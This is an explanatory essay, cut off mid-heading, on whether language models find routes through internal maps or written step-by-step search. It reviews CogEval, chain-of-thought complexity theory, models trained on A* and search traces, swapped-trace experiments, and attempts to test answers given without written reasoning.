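# What correct routes show about language models: internal maps and step-by-step search

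## Four ways to produce a correct route

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from huge collections of text to continue whatever text a user gives them. If a user writes down which streets join which places and asks for the way from one place to another, the model often answers correctly. The answer alone does not show how the model found the route, because different methods can produce identical answers. A system might take the route from an internal map of the town, or it might have no map and find the route by going back through the written description and trying one street after another.

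A model that has built a map of a town should need less computation for the second question about it than for the first, and might still be able to answer once the description is gone, whereas a model that searches the description has to start again each time. *Cognitive Maps in Language Models* (Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues, 2025) reports both methods in small models trained to navigate grids. Some found correct routes using internal coordinates, and others used a procedure that kept relying on the directions in the text.

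### How a language model produces an answer

A language model handles text as tokens, which are short words or pieces of words. As *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models* (Qin, Cohen and Reddy, 2026) describes, the model assigns each token a vector, which is a list of numbers, and updates these vectors through a sequence of layers. Within each layer, a mechanism called self-attention retrieves information from earlier tokens. One run through all the layers is called a forward pass, and it produces one new token. The model adds that token to the text and runs again, so an answer of twenty tokens takes twenty forward passes.

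The context is the text the model can read in a given pass: the user's description, the question, and whatever the model has written so far. *GraphNIAH* (Tran and Saparov, 2026) reports a limit of 2,048 tokens for GPT-3 in 2020 and a million for DeepSeek-V4 in 2026. Describing a small street network takes perhaps a hundred tokens, so for the questions considered here, the whole description is normally in the context while the model answers.

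Many models write out intermediate text before they answer. This written reasoning, also called chain of thought or a scratchpad, is part of the computation, because each token joins the context and later forward passes can use it. For example, a model can write that the streets from A lead to B and H, explore B, and then return to H. A direct answer has no written reasoning before it, so any work it requires has to happen inside the forward passes. If that work is a search, it is called a latent search, because its intermediate steps are not written out.

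### What "cognitive map" means

The psychologist Edward Tolman used the phrase "cognitive map" in the 1940s for an internal representation of an environment that is more than a chain of learned associations. Researchers now widely accept that people and animals have cognitive maps, but they have long disagreed about what form the maps take, as Peer, Brunec and colleagues describe in *Structuring Knowledge with Cognitive Maps and Cognitive Graphs*. John O'Keefe and Lynn Nadel argued in 1978 for positions in ordinary Euclidean space, while others proposed networks of places joined by paths. Researchers who study language models use the term even more loosely. In *Evaluating Cognitive Maps and Planning in Large Language Models with CogEval*, Momennejad, Hasanbeig and colleagues (2023) apply it to any representation of the relational structure underlying a task.

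An internal map can be a graph or a layout, and using one term for both hides a difference that matters for routes. An internal graph records which places connect, and the model must still traverse it to answer a question. An internal layout gives each place a position, so the model can work out distance and direction without tracing connections. Either one counts as a reusable internal map if the model can use it for many different questions.

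### One town, four ways

An example town has eight places, A to H, joined in a ring by the streets A-B, B-C, C-D, D-E, E-F, F-G, G-H and H-A. One extra street joins B to F. The shortest route from A to E, meaning the one with the fewest steps, is A-B-F-E, which takes three. If the street B-F closes, A-B-C-D-E and A-H-G-F-E tie for shortest, at four steps each.

A system could have a stored route, meaning that it has A-B-F-E in memory as a finished answer. *From Cognitive Maps to Cognitive Graphs* (Chrastil and Warren, 2014) describes the human counterpart as a series of associations between places and actions, such as turning a certain way at a certain corner. A stored route takes almost no work to use, but it only works for one pair of places. The town has 28 pairs, so a system that relied only on stored routes would need 28 of them, even if each one worked in both directions.

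To search over the text, the model needs nothing in memory beforehand. Starting from A, it finds in the description that A connects to B and H. B leads to C and F, and H leads to G. In the third round, F leads to E, which ends the search. Checking all the nearer places before any farther ones is called breadth-first search, and it guarantees a route with the fewest steps. Depth-first search follows one branch as far as it goes before backing up. It might return A-B-C-D-E, which is valid but one step longer than necessary. With either method, the model has to start over when it is next asked for a route from C to G.

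With an internal graph, the model stores the same nine connections in its internal states. It may have learned them during training, if the town appeared in the training text, or while processing the description. Qin and colleagues report something similar for relations stated in a prompt, which models stored mostly as pairwise links and combined when a question required it. The model still has to trace the route from A to B to F to E. Chrastil and Warren give the example of a visitor who wanders round a new city, passes a coffee shop, and later wants to get there from the hotel. A visitor who has learned the network of streets can take a shorter path than the original one, even if they have never walked it.

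An internal layout gives the positions of the places but not the streets between them. If the eight places stand at equal intervals around a circle, the layout shows at once that E is directly opposite A. But A's neighbours B and H are equally near to E, so the positions give no reason to prefer B, and a walker who chose H would need four steps. To produce A-B-F-E reliably, a model that uses a layout also needs some record of which streets exist.

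The four ways part company when the question changes.

| | New pair: C to G | B-F closes: A to E | Distance from A to E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored route | No answer, unless C to G has a stored route of its own | A-B-F-E as before, now wrong | Three steps, by counting along the stored route |
| Search over the text | C-B-F-G, after a fresh search | A four-step route, if the text mentions the closure | Steps after a search; straight-line distance only if the text gives lengths and angles |
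| Internal graph | C-B-F-G, after tracing the links | A four-step route, once the record drops the link | Steps after tracing; straight-line distance only if the links carry lengths and angles |
| Internal layout | Direction at once; the route needs a record of the streets | Positions unchanged, so no sign of the closure | Straight-line distance at once; steps need a record of the streets |

These tests are weaker than they look, because closing B-F changes the shortest route for only seven of the 28 pairs (A-E, A-F, B-E, B-F, B-G, C-F and C-G). A system that had only memorized the original routes would still be right on the other 21, so it would average 75 percent on pairs drawn at random.

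On the circle, D and F are equally far from A in a straight line, but F is two steps away and D is three, so a model that has only counted streets should wrongly answer that F is nearer in a straight line. A correct answer still would not show that the model represents the layout, because a graph can also carry labels for the length of each street and the angles between streets. According to *Route selection in non-Euclidean virtual environments* (2021), these labels could in theory become so accurate that the graph would be indistinguishable from a Euclidean map on pointing tasks.

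The hardest pair to tell apart is search over the text and an internal graph. Their rows in the table are nearly the same because both must trace a path through a list of connections.

### Search needs something to search

One system can use both a map and a search, because a map is a record and a search is a procedure. Research on the brain describes the two working together. In the University of Cambridge's *What's going on in our brains when we plan?*, a news article about a study in *Nature Neuroscience*, study co-author Marcelo Mattar describes the prefrontal cortex as testing possible actions on a cognitive map held in the hippocampus. Peer and colleagues conclude that people may also have both a graph and a layout of the same environment, and use one or the other depending on the surroundings and the task.

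*Goal-directed navigation in humans and deep reinforcement learning agents* (Lan, Hunt and Summerfield, 2025) gives an idea of how people mix methods. Participants looked for a goal on an unfamiliar grid of 64 squares. They could move by choosing either a direction or a neighbouring square, identified only by its picture. Almost any mix of the two could get them to the goal, but they took the fewest steps when they were free to switch. They chose directions about 74 percent of the time on open grids and 64 percent on grids with obstacles, and tended to choose squares when they were next to the goal or a landmark.

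The choice between "map" and "search" is slightly misleading for language models, because any search for a route from A to E needs a set of connections to search. The dispute is about whether those connections are in the text or in the model's internal states, and whether the model can use the same record of them to answer many questions. A model that forms an internal graph while processing the description, and then writes out a search using that graph, could produce the same written reasoning, line for line, as a model that goes back to the description at every step.

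### CogEval and its scores

CogEval, from 2023, is the best-known early attempt to test language models for cognitive maps. Momennejad and colleagues designed it as a general protocol for evaluating cognitive abilities and first applied it to maps and planning. They tested eight models: GPT-4, GPT-3.5, OpenAI's older davinci-003, Google's Bard, Anthropic's Claude 1, a Cohere model, LLaMA-13B and Alpaca-7B. None of these is near the frontier now, and the scores are of interest mainly because of the conclusions people drew from them.

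The tasks used six graphs from earlier experiments with people. Momennejad and colleagues label two of them as lines, of 7 and 13 nodes, and one as a tree of 7 nodes. The other three, with 15, 16 and 21 nodes, consist of dense clusters with few connections between them. The nodes could be rooms, or people with social ties. The researchers tested 15 task conditions and varied the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. The original experiments had used videos or images, so the new written prompts were unlikely to have appeared in any training data.

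A sample prompt describes a lobby with two doors. Room 1 leads to room 3 and then to room 5, where a chest holds 10 dollars. Room 2 leads to room 4 and then to room 6, where the chest holds 50. The question is which room to choose from the lobby to make the most money. Follow-up prompts change the rewards or the layout. In reward revaluation, the chest in room 5 now holds 100 dollars. In transition revaluation, room 3 now leads to room 6 and room 4 to room 5. A shortcut prompt adds a room 7 that opens directly onto room 6, and a detour prompt blocks the usual door and offers another way through new rooms. These changes correspond to the closed street in the eight-place town.

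GPT-4 did best overall, but its average score fell from 0.99 when the goal was one step away to 0.82 at two steps and 0.55 at three. It scored 0.67 on reward revaluation, 0.60 on transition revaluation and 0.55 on the ordinary detours. These middling averages are hard to interpret because random guessing would get the sample question right half the time. Graph size alone did not explain the difficulty. Momennejad and colleagues found worse performance on the 7-node tree than on the longer line, and worse on the 15-node clustered graph than on the 16-node one, which has more paths between its clusters.

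On the clustered graphs, models failed mainly by inventing connections, giving routes longer than necessary, or going round in loops. More than 20 percent of GPT-4's four-step plans contained invented connections. When asked 30 times for the shortest path to a place one cluster away, GPT-4 never found it at temperature 0 and found it at most 10 percent of the time at higher temperatures. Yet the models did well when asked to list which rooms or items were connected.

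Momennejad and colleagues concluded that the models had little or no capacity for cognitive maps, and that success on the simple graphs might come from "cached or memorized routes". Their sample prompt fits that reading, because it describes both routes in full and the model only has to compare the chests. After a change, the model has to alter one step of a route already in the prompt. For the larger graphs, the prompt gives only single connections, so the model has to assemble the route.

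The negative conclusion has weaker support. A model that can list the connections has access to them, in the text or internally, but could still be bad at chaining them together. The abstract of the CogEval paper names both possible faults, failing to grasp the structure and failing to work out a path from it, and either could produce a low score. More recent models show the second fault on a larger scale. Tran and Saparov gave models long texts about scientific papers and their references, containing every fact the models needed, and asked whether a chain of citations connected one paper to another. When the chain ran to 16 or 32 papers, the GPT-5.6 and Qwen3.5 models did no better than guessing on yes-or-no questions, mostly because they answered no.

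In a second experiment, Momennejad and colleagues added a description of either breadth-first or depth-first search to GPT-4's prompt. Both descriptions helped GPT-4 find shortest paths within a cluster. Only the breadth-first description helped with paths into the next cluster, and it helped only slightly, at one of the three temperatures. The researchers called the effects neither consistent nor monotonic.

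Organising the work more thoroughly gave much better results. In *Improving Planning with Large Language Models*, Mondal, Webb and Momennejad (2023) split the work among several copies of GPT-4, using a CogEval environment that had been especially hard for language models. One copy proposed moves, another rejected any that broke the rules, and others predicted and rated the results so that the system could look several moves ahead. The system solved every problem that asked for the best route to the larger of two rewards. With only the proposing and checking copies, it was perfect on two-step and three-step paths and nearly perfect on four-step ones. It was weaker when the rewards changed, doing about as well as simpler methods.

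The system used GPT-4 without retraining it or giving it a map. It solved more of the route problems than GPT-4 did with ordinary prompts because a program around the model organised the search and threw out invalid moves. If GPT-4 had no internal map before, it still had none afterwards, and the near-perfect scores would have been the same whether or not it had one.

Accuracy in CogEval generally does not show which of the four ways produced an answer. GPT-4 was almost always right on one-step routes, but the prompt states those connections, so all four ways would produce the correct answer. On the shortcut without teleportation, GPT-4 scored 0.56 normally and 1.00 with an added prompt that encouraged step-by-step reasoning. Search over the text would explain this improvement, but so would an internal graph that the model needed several written steps to traverse. The 15 conditions varied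 the distance, the rewards and the connections, but none removed the description before the question, ruled out written reasoning, or measured whether a tenth question about the same rooms took less work than the first.

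## How written reasoning finds a route

### Breadth-first search, one token at a time

Suppose a model has to find the shortest route from A to E using a prompt that lists the nine streets of the eight-place town. To search breadth-first in writing, it keeps a queue, which is a list of places it has found but not yet explored. It takes the first place off the queue, writes down that place's neighbours, and adds any new ones to the end of the queue, noting which place led to them. Researchers call these steps expanding a place. The table shows the whole search.

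| Place expanded | Its neighbours in the description | New places and what led to them | Queue afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B, H | B from A, H from A | B, H |
| B | A, C, F | C from B, F from B | H, C, F |
| H | A, G | G from H | C, F, G |
| C | B, D | D from C | F, G, D |
| F | B, E, G | E from F | Search over |

The model then reads its notes backwards. E came from F, F from B, and B from A, so the route is A-B-F-E.

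Most forward passes in this search do something simple. After the model writes that it is expanding B, attention finds the streets in the description that have B at one end, and the next few passes copy the letters at their other ends. To decide whether A is new, the model checks whether it has already written A as a found place. To write the next queue, it copies the old one without its first letter and adds C and F.

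None of these passes needs an internal map of the whole town, because the text records the state of the search. A different model, or a person who doesn't know the town, could finish the search from the street list and the first three rows of the table.

The copying has to be accurate. If the model leaves out F when it writes the queue in the third row, it then expands C, G and D and returns A-B-C-D-E, which is valid but one step too long.

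### What written steps add

Each lookup in the search depends on an earlier one, so the model cannot look up F's neighbours until it has found that B leads to F. A forward pass goes through the layers only once, so the number of layers limits how many dependent lookups it can make. Once the model has written a result as a token, the next pass can start from that result and use all the layers again. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, describe this as a limit on serial steps. When a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, answers directly, its number of layers sets the limit, and writing T tokens first raises the limit to T.

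Theorists compare transformers with Boolean circuits, networks of AND, OR and NOT gates. A circuit's depth is the longest chain of gates from input to output. The class TC0 contains the problems that circuits can solve when their depth stays constant as the input grows and their number of gates grows only polynomially. Gates in these circuits can take any number of inputs, and some are majority gates, which output 1 when more than half of their inputs are 1. According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), an overview of the theory, essentially all known results place the problems that transformers can solve without written reasoning inside TC0.

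Finding routes in large networks probably lies outside TC0. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, discuss directed graph connectivity, which means deciding whether any route leads from one place to another when all the streets are one-way. Under standard conjectures, transformers cannot solve this problem for networks of every size if they answer directly or if the number of written steps grows only with the logarithm of the input length. With a quadratic number of steps, a transformer can run a known linear-time algorithm for the problem. With a polynomial number, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P, those that ordinary computers can solve in polynomial time.

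Li and colleagues explain why a logarithmic number of tokens adds so little. A circuit can check every possible text of that length in parallel and keep the one the model would have written. There are only polynomially many such texts, so the circuit stays small and shallow.

Their main theorem covers longer texts. For any polynomial T(n), where n is the input length, a transformer with T(n) written steps can compute whatever a circuit with T(n) gates can. The proof gives each gate one token. At each position, a vector in the model specifies the next gate's type and which two earlier values feed into it. Attention fetches those values, the rest of the layer computes the gate's output, and the model writes it as the next token. Written breadth-first search works in much the same way, with places and queues instead of ones and zeros.

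The theorems that limit direct answers assume that the numbers inside the model have few bits of precision, either a constant number or one that grows with the logarithm of the input length, and that unproved conjectures about complexity classes are true. For the positive results, Merrill and Sabharwal idealise attention so that it spreads its weight evenly over the tokens it selects, and they slightly change how the network normalises its vectors. Li and colleagues allow a different model for each input length. Both positive results show that suitable weights exist, not that training will find them. The theorems concern what happens as inputs grow, so they do not rule out a latent search of a town with eight places.

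Li and colleagues also trained transformers on problems of this kind. In one, the model had to work out the combined effect of a series of shuffles of five objects. Some models learned to write the result after each shuffle. To test whether the extra training information alone explained any advantage, others received the same intermediate results as training targets but could not read them back as input. Only the models that wrote the intermediate results solved the task well. The other models' accuracy mostly stayed around 20 percent, the same as guessing one of five positions.

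### Models trained on search traces

In early 2024, two groups trained small transformers from scratch on traces, which are written records of a search program's steps. In *Beyond A**, Lehnert, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) used mazes and a search algorithm called A* (pronounced "A star"). A* expands the place with the lowest total of steps taken so far and estimated steps still to go. In the mazes, the estimate was the horizontal plus the vertical distance to the goal. The trace had a "create" entry for each cell the program found and a "close" entry for each cell it expanded. Each entry gave the cell's coordinates and both step counts.

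Some of the models learned to write the trace and then the route, while others learned to write only the route. The models with traces did better than the route-only models, even much larger ones, and needed far fewer training mazes. For more than 90 percent of the test mazes, they reproduced the A* output exactly, although it was thousands of tokens long.

The researchers then used Sokoban, a puzzle in which a worker pushes boxes onto docks. They sampled many traces from a trained model, kept those that were shorter than the original and still ended in an optimal solution, and trained the model further on them. The resulting model, Searchformer, solved 93.7 percent of the test puzzles optimally, with 26.8 percent fewer search steps on average than the A* program.

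*Stream of Search (SoS)* (Gandhi, Lee and colleagues, 2024) used Countdown, a game in which a player combines four numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. The 500,000 training traces came from 12 versions of breadth-first and depth-first search, and included dead ends and backtracking. Only about 57 percent of the traces reached the target, but a model trained on them solved 51.27 percent of new problems, compared with 25.73 percent for a model trained on 500,000 clean solutions. The model trained on search traces did not closely copy any one of the 12 methods.

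Gandhi and colleagues counted a problem as solved only if the correct solution appeared in the written search trace. Searchformer outputs its route separately, after the trace, so a model could learn to write something that looks like A* and then produce the route some other way.

### Traces from the wrong maze

To investigate this possibility, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (*Beyond Semantics*, 2025) trained transformers with about 380 million parameters on mazes of 30 by 30 cells, using A* traces in Searchformer's format. They wrote a program that replays a trace and rejects it at the first error, such as entering a wall or expanding a cell that the search has not found. The program also rejects a trace that leads to a different route from the one the model gives.

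For the main comparison, the researchers kept every training maze and its correct route but shuffled the traces among the mazes. Each swapped trace was still a proper record of an A* search, but of another maze with a different start and goal. The models trained on 500,000 mazes, generated either by Wilson's algorithm, which makes mazes without loops, or by Searchformer's method of scattering walls at random. The tests also used other kinds of maze, including caves made by the Drunkard's Walk method. In the table, a route is correct if it reaches the goal legally, even if it is not the shortest.

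| Training mazes | Traces in training | Correct routes, same kind of maze | Correct routes, Drunkard's Walk | Valid traces among correct routes, same kind of maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson | None | 10.0% | 0.1% | No traces |
| Wilson | Correct | 79.9% | 0.0% | 97.7% |
| Wilson | Swapped | 83.3% | 11.7% | 0% |
| Searchformer-style | Correct | 56.2% | 62.1% | 81.1% |
| Searchformer-style | Swapped | 89.1% | 95.4% | 0% |

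Across five kinds of test maze and both training sets, the models with swapped traces did better than those with correct traces in nine of ten comparisons. The swapped-trace models wrote traces in the format of an A* search, but none was valid. Most began by trying to expand a cell that the search had not found, or by entering a wall.

The models trained on correct traces are more informative about ordinary written reasoning, because their traces usually describe the right maze. Even so, almost one in five correct routes from the Searchformer-style model followed an invalid trace. In about 8 percent of the Wilson model's responses, the trace obeyed the rules of A*, but the model then gave a different route from the one it had found. Further training with reinforcement learning raised the Searchformer-style model's accuracy on its own kind of maze from 56.2 to 89.1 percent, while its share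 of valid traces fell from 81.1 to 43.4 percent.

The researchers also fine-tuned a larger model, Qwen3-8B, which had already learned from general text, on 50,000 Wilson mazes, and wrote the traces in English. It solved 99.7 percent of new Wilson mazes when trained without traces, 100 percent with correct traces and 98.0 percent with swapped ones. On mazes with long corridors, made by a depth-first method, the scores were 78.2, 99.3 and 76.6 percent. Valmeekam and colleagues call these results largely consistent with the others, but here swapped traces gave no advantage over none, and correct traces helped a great deal on the long corridors.

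It is unclear why irrelevant traces helped the smaller models. In *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) speculate that such text gives a model a scaffold for fitting the solutions. They accept that the text improves performance, but they object to treating it as a readable account of how the model reached its answer. Their objection does not extend to research into how the text helps the model.

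There is also strong evidence that the content of written reasoning can matter. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) considers what happens when a model's finished reasoning is replaced with something that doesn't depend on its content, such as filler tokens. It proves that if the model then answers in a fixed number of forward passes, its accuracy can be no higher than the best a constant-depth circuit could achieve on the task. Filler gives the model more positions to process in parallel, but no more steps that build on earlier ones.

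He and colleagues tested this on a problem with 60 possible answers, in which a model had to combine a long series of rotations. Small transformers that wrote out every running result were always right on series of up to 128 rotations. When the researchers replaced that text, accuracy fell to between 1.5 and 1.9 percent, about the same as guessing. In larger reasoning models, replacing the text with filler cut accuracy on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, by 52 to 60 percentage points.

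These findings do not contradict the maze results. Valmeekam and colleagues trained models on irrelevant text from the start, whereas He and colleagues removed text from models that had learned to use it. Writing out a maze route also gives the model time to compute, since a route of 50 cells takes at least 50 forward passes. The theorem does not require the reasoning to be readable, so a trace could contribute to the answer in a way that neither a person nor the A* checker would recognise.

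A valid trace that leads to the model's own route is therefore good but incomplete evidence of search over the text. A more convincing test would change the trace after the model writes it, for example by removing F from the queue, and check whether the route changes to match. The swapped-trace experiments changed the training data instead, so they show that a model can do without a relevant trace, but not that models usually ignore the traces they write.

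### Maps written on the page

Written reasoning can also contain a map. In *How Language Models Extrapolate Outside the Training Data*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024) trained a language model to write out what they call a cognitive map before it planned a route. Each prompt described a grid's size, start, goal and obstacles in words, and each grid had exactly one valid route. The model was trained on 50,000 grids of up to 10 by 10 cells and tested on 3,000 grids of up to 20 by 20.

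The model wrote the map in three parts: it listed the possible moves from each cell, wrote down where each would lead, and, once it had reached the goal, traced the route back. Only one of the map's two versions marked dead ends, and the model could build either version from the start or from the goal. For comparison, one model gave the route with no written reasoning, and another used ordinary written reasoning, which in this experiment meant listing the cells of the route in reverse.

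The best map version, which started from the goal and left dead ends unmarked, produced the optimal route for 76.5 percent of the test grids. Ordinary written reasoning did so for 26.5 percent at best, and direct answers for 19.0 percent. The other two methods largely failed on grids bigger than the training grids. Performance with maps declined more slowly, and the model still solved over 20 percent of problems whose descriptions were twice as long as any in the training set.

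Kim and colleagues' model writes something very close to the breadth-first table above. It lists neighbours until the goal appears, then traces the route back. The "ordinary" reasoning contains only the route, with no room to try a wrong turn and recover. The experiment therefore compares writing out a search with writing out its result, and the large gap agrees with what Gandhi and colleagues found in Countdown. Kim and colleagues treat success on larger grids as a sign that a model has a cognitive map, but a search procedure that works on a small grid should also work on a larger one, as long as the model can keep track of the search accurately.

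In 2024, Kim and colleagues showed Llama-3-70B, GPT-4o and OpenAI's o1 up to four examples, but the models did not produce useful maps of this kind. More recent models write maps without training for this task. Rodríguez Salgado (2026), in *From Pixels to BFS*, gave models pictures of mazes and asked for the shortest path. GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, solved 96 of the 100 mazes in the main set. The models typically turned the picture into a text grid and then searched it step by step in words. They went back to this method even when the prompt told them not to build a grid or search a graph.

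A text grid is more of a map than Kim's tree of moves, because it gives the position of every cell, including those the search never reaches. With a correct text grid in place of the picture, Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from solving 6 percent of mazes to 80 percent, and Claude Opus 4.7 from 31 to 90 percent. These models could search well enough but often misread the picture. This is firmer evidence than the traces alone that the routes depend on the quality of the grid, because Rodríguez Salgado changed what the models had to search and measured the effect on their answers.

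It is debatable whether a map the model has written out counts as its own. The model made the map, and as long as it stays in the context, later forward passes can use it, even to answer a question about a different start and goal. People also draw maps and then follow them, and we would still say that a person following a hand-drawn map has a map. A researcher could check whether the model was using its map by erasing one street and asking again.

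The main argument against counting a written map as an internal one is that it disappears with the text. If someone clears the context and asks about the same town, the model has to start again from the description. A different model could also use the text equally well, so finding a route with it shows little about the internal states of the model that wrote it.

A record of a search may also be less complete than it looks. The table at the start of this section mentions all eight places but omits the street between D and E, because the search ended before the model expanded either place. A model that relied on the table to get from D to E would take four steps (D-C-B-F-E) instead of one.

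A written grid can be a reusable map, but it is not an internal one. A model that draws the grid from a description in the prompt and then searches it is still searching text, although the grid is better organised than the description.

If the prompt instead names a real town without describing it, and the model writes out a correct list of how the streets connect, those connections must have come from its training. The model may hold them as a graph or only as a memorised list, but either way it had the information before it wrote anything, even if it needed to write out its reasoning to find the route.

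## What answering without written reasoning shows

Researchers can test whether a model needs to write out a search to find a route by asking it to answer directly. If it still gets the route right, it must have found it some other way. But this test is harder to set up than it sounds, and a model can do a surprising amount of searching inside its forward passes.

### Keeping the reasoning out

The simplest way to prevent written reasoning is to tell the model to give only the answer, but some models don't follow the instruction. *The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) left Qwen 2.5-7B out of one experiment because it kept writing out its reasoning despite being told not to.

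Many recent models automatically write out reasoning before they reply, and the companies that run them may not show it to users, so a one-letter reply can follow thousands of tokens of search. According to OpenAI's guide to its reasoning models, they write anywhere from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens. OpenAI's interface hides these tokens but reports how many there were, so a researcher can check that the model wrote none before answering.

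Outsiders cannot turn off written reasoning completely in some of the strongest models. As of November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol reject any request that sets their reasoning effort to "none". According to Anthropic, Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 return an error if a user tries to disable thinking, although Sonnet 5.5 has another setting that turns off the thinking before a reply, except at the highest effort levels. Most of the evidence on answering without written reasoning therefore comes from older or smaller models.

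The answer itself can also serve partly as written reasoning. Suppose a model has to give the whole route from A to E in the eight-place town, and it begins with A-B. B is now in the context, so the next forward pass only has to find the way from B to E. Once the model has written F, E is only one street away.

Only the first choice, B instead of H, requires the model to look all the way to E. A stricter test is therefore to ask only for the first place after A, or only for the number of steps. Both answers are easier to guess than a whole route. A has two neighbours, so a guess at the first step is right half the time. A model that always answers "two" for the number of steps is right for 12 of the town's 28 pairs.

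### Four models in a maze

In *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared answers with and without step-by-step prompting. They tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-Chat on mazes from 5 by 5 to 9 by 9 cells, with 50 of each size. The start and goal were in opposite corners. The prompt gave the maze either as a list of connected cells or as a grid of text characters, with a symbol for each wall and open cell.

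The base prompt asked for the route as a series of coordinates. A second prompt told the model to reason step by step before giving the route, and a third asked for the route first and an explanation afterwards. The table gives the share of correct routes on the 5 by 5 connection lists when the prompt contained no examples.

| Model | Base prompt | Reasoning, then route | Route, then explanation |
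|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.08 | 0.86 | 0.78 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.00 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 0.14 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.16 |

Step-by-step prompting seems to have made a large difference to three of the models and none to GPT-5-mini. It helped less with bigger mazes. On the 9 by 9 lists, Gemini's score rose from 0.02 to 0.42 and Claude's from 0.00 to 0.24. On the drawn 5 by 5 grids, Gemini scored 0.34 with or without the prompting. Li, Zhu and colleagues concluded that the models did not have robust spatial world models and could find routes only under narrow conditions.

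For the base scores to measure direct answers, the models' built-in reasoning has to have been off, and the paper does not report whether it was. The default settings differed:

- Gemini 2.5 models think by default, according to Google's *Gemini thinking*, and decide for themselves how much to think about each prompt. A user can turn this off by setting the thinking budget to zero.
- GPT-5-mini could not turn its reasoning off at all. Microsoft's *ReasoningEffort type*, a page of technical documentation, lists medium effort as the default for every model before GPT-5.1 and notes that none of them supports "none". The nearest thing was the "minimal" setting that came with the GPT-5 family, as described in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5 for developers*.
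- Claude Haiku 4.5 probably did not reason unless asked. Anthropic states that extended thinking is off by default in Sonnet 4.5, a model of the same generation.
- DeepSeek-Chat is the name for DeepSeek's non-thinking mode, according to the cloud company Vercel.

If the researchers kept the default settings, the base prompt produced close to direct answers from Claude and DeepSeek, but Gemini and GPT-5-mini were already reasoning. This would explain why an instruction to reason didn't improve GPT-5-mini's scores, but not why they were so low. Gemini's jump from 0.08 to 0.86 would also be hard to explain, unless the base prompt led it to reason very little.

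The last column of the table raises another difficulty, because Claude scored 0.74 when told to give the route before explaining it. An explanation written after the route cannot help the model find it. Claude may be able to produce most of these routes directly, in which case its base score of 0.00 greatly understates its ability. Or it may have reasoned before giving the route, despite the instruction, in which case these were not direct answers. Written reasoning could account for most of the jump from 0.00 to 0.78 only if Claude reasoned first.

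The zeros may not reflect Claude's ability. With the base prompt and connection lists, Claude scored 0.28 on 6 by 6 mazes and 0.00 at every other size. The same pattern appeared when the prompt included three or five examples. A model that can solve 14 of 50 mazes at 6 by 6 is unlikely to solve none of the 50 at 5 by 5. If it had a 28 percent chance of solving each smaller maze, the probability of failing all 50 would be less than one in ten million. A likelier explanation is that the scoring did not recognise the form of Claude's replies. With the base prompt, three examples raised DeepSeek's score from 0.14 to 0.48 and Gemini's from 0.08 to 0.32, possibly because they showed the models how to set out the route.

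Some of the failures were real routing errors. Li, Zhu and colleagues plotted the models' routes and found that the most common error was to head straight for the goal, ignoring the walls.

The scoring also counted a route as correct only if it exactly matched the reference solution, although the mazes contained loops and many had more than one valid route. In the eight-place town with B-F closed, A-B-C-D-E would count as correct and A-H-G-F-E, which is just as short, would count as wrong. The paper describes the task in one place as finding a valid route and in another as finding the shortest. The strict scoring may have lowered GPT-5-mini's score the most. In a separate task with 5 by 5 mazes, it correctly answered every question about which of two places was nearer by path, which is hard to do without finding short routes.

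The experiment shows that prompts can change scores a great deal, but not how well these models find routes without written reasoning. A better test would be to ask for only the first step, confirm that the hidden token count was zero, and accept any first step that begins a shortest route.

### Star graphs

Xu and colleagues ran a cleaner test using star graphs, networks in which several branches of equal length lead out from one place. For example, three branches of three places each might start from place 7: 7-5-1-8, 7-2-9-4 and 7-3-6-10. The prompt lists the nine links in random order (9-4, 7-5, 3-6, 1-8, 7-3, 2-9, 6-10, 7-2, 5-1), and the model must give the first place on the way from 7 to 8, which is 5.

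A model that knows only that the answer must be next to 7 can choose among 5, 2 and 3, and will be right one time in three. Nothing about 5 itself distinguishes it from 2 and 3, because each appears in two links, one of them to 7, and all three branches are the same length. The numbers are assigned at random for each graph, so a route or map stored during training would not help. The model has to trace the links back from 8 to 1 to 5, or follow all the branches outwards until one of them reaches 8.

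Xu and colleagues call this a three-step problem, after the length of the branch. They did not use branches of two places, because the answer would be the place next to the goal, which a model can find without looking further.

Since guessing is easier with fewer branches, they converted accuracy into a skill score. With k branches, guessing is right 1/k of the time, and

skill = (accuracy − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k).

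A score of 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing. A model that gets 60 percent right scores 0.2 with two branches, 0.4 with three and about 0.56 with ten. Xu and colleagues counted a model as able to handle a given number of steps if it did clearly better than guessing for at least one of five branch counts (2, 3, 4, 5 or 10). This standard is generous because a model could pass with a fairly low score.

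The researchers trained some of the models on the task beforehand, giving them the correct first place for each graph but none of the steps in between. Each training run used branches of only one length. OpenAI does not let outsiders train GPT-5.4, so the researchers tested it with prompts alone and set its reasoning effort to "none".

| Model | Preparation | Most steps solved |
|---|---|---|
| Small transformer with 8 layers | Trained from scratch | 3 |
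| Qwen 2.5-7B | Fine-tuned | 3 |
| Qwen 2.5-32B and Qwen3-8B | Fine-tuned | 4 |
| Qwen3-32B and GPT-4o | Fine-tuned | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 | Instructions only | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 | Three examples in the prompt | 7 |

The small transformer has 1.6 million parameters, so a very large increase in size added only a few more steps. Larger models handled many branches better. Qwen 2.5-7B perfectly solved three-step problems with ten branches, which the small transformer could not solve.

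The prompts for GPT-5.4 required the answer to be inside a tag, so the model wrote a few fixed tokens before the number. Filler tokens like these do not give a model a longer chain of dependent steps.

### Why the models stopped where they did

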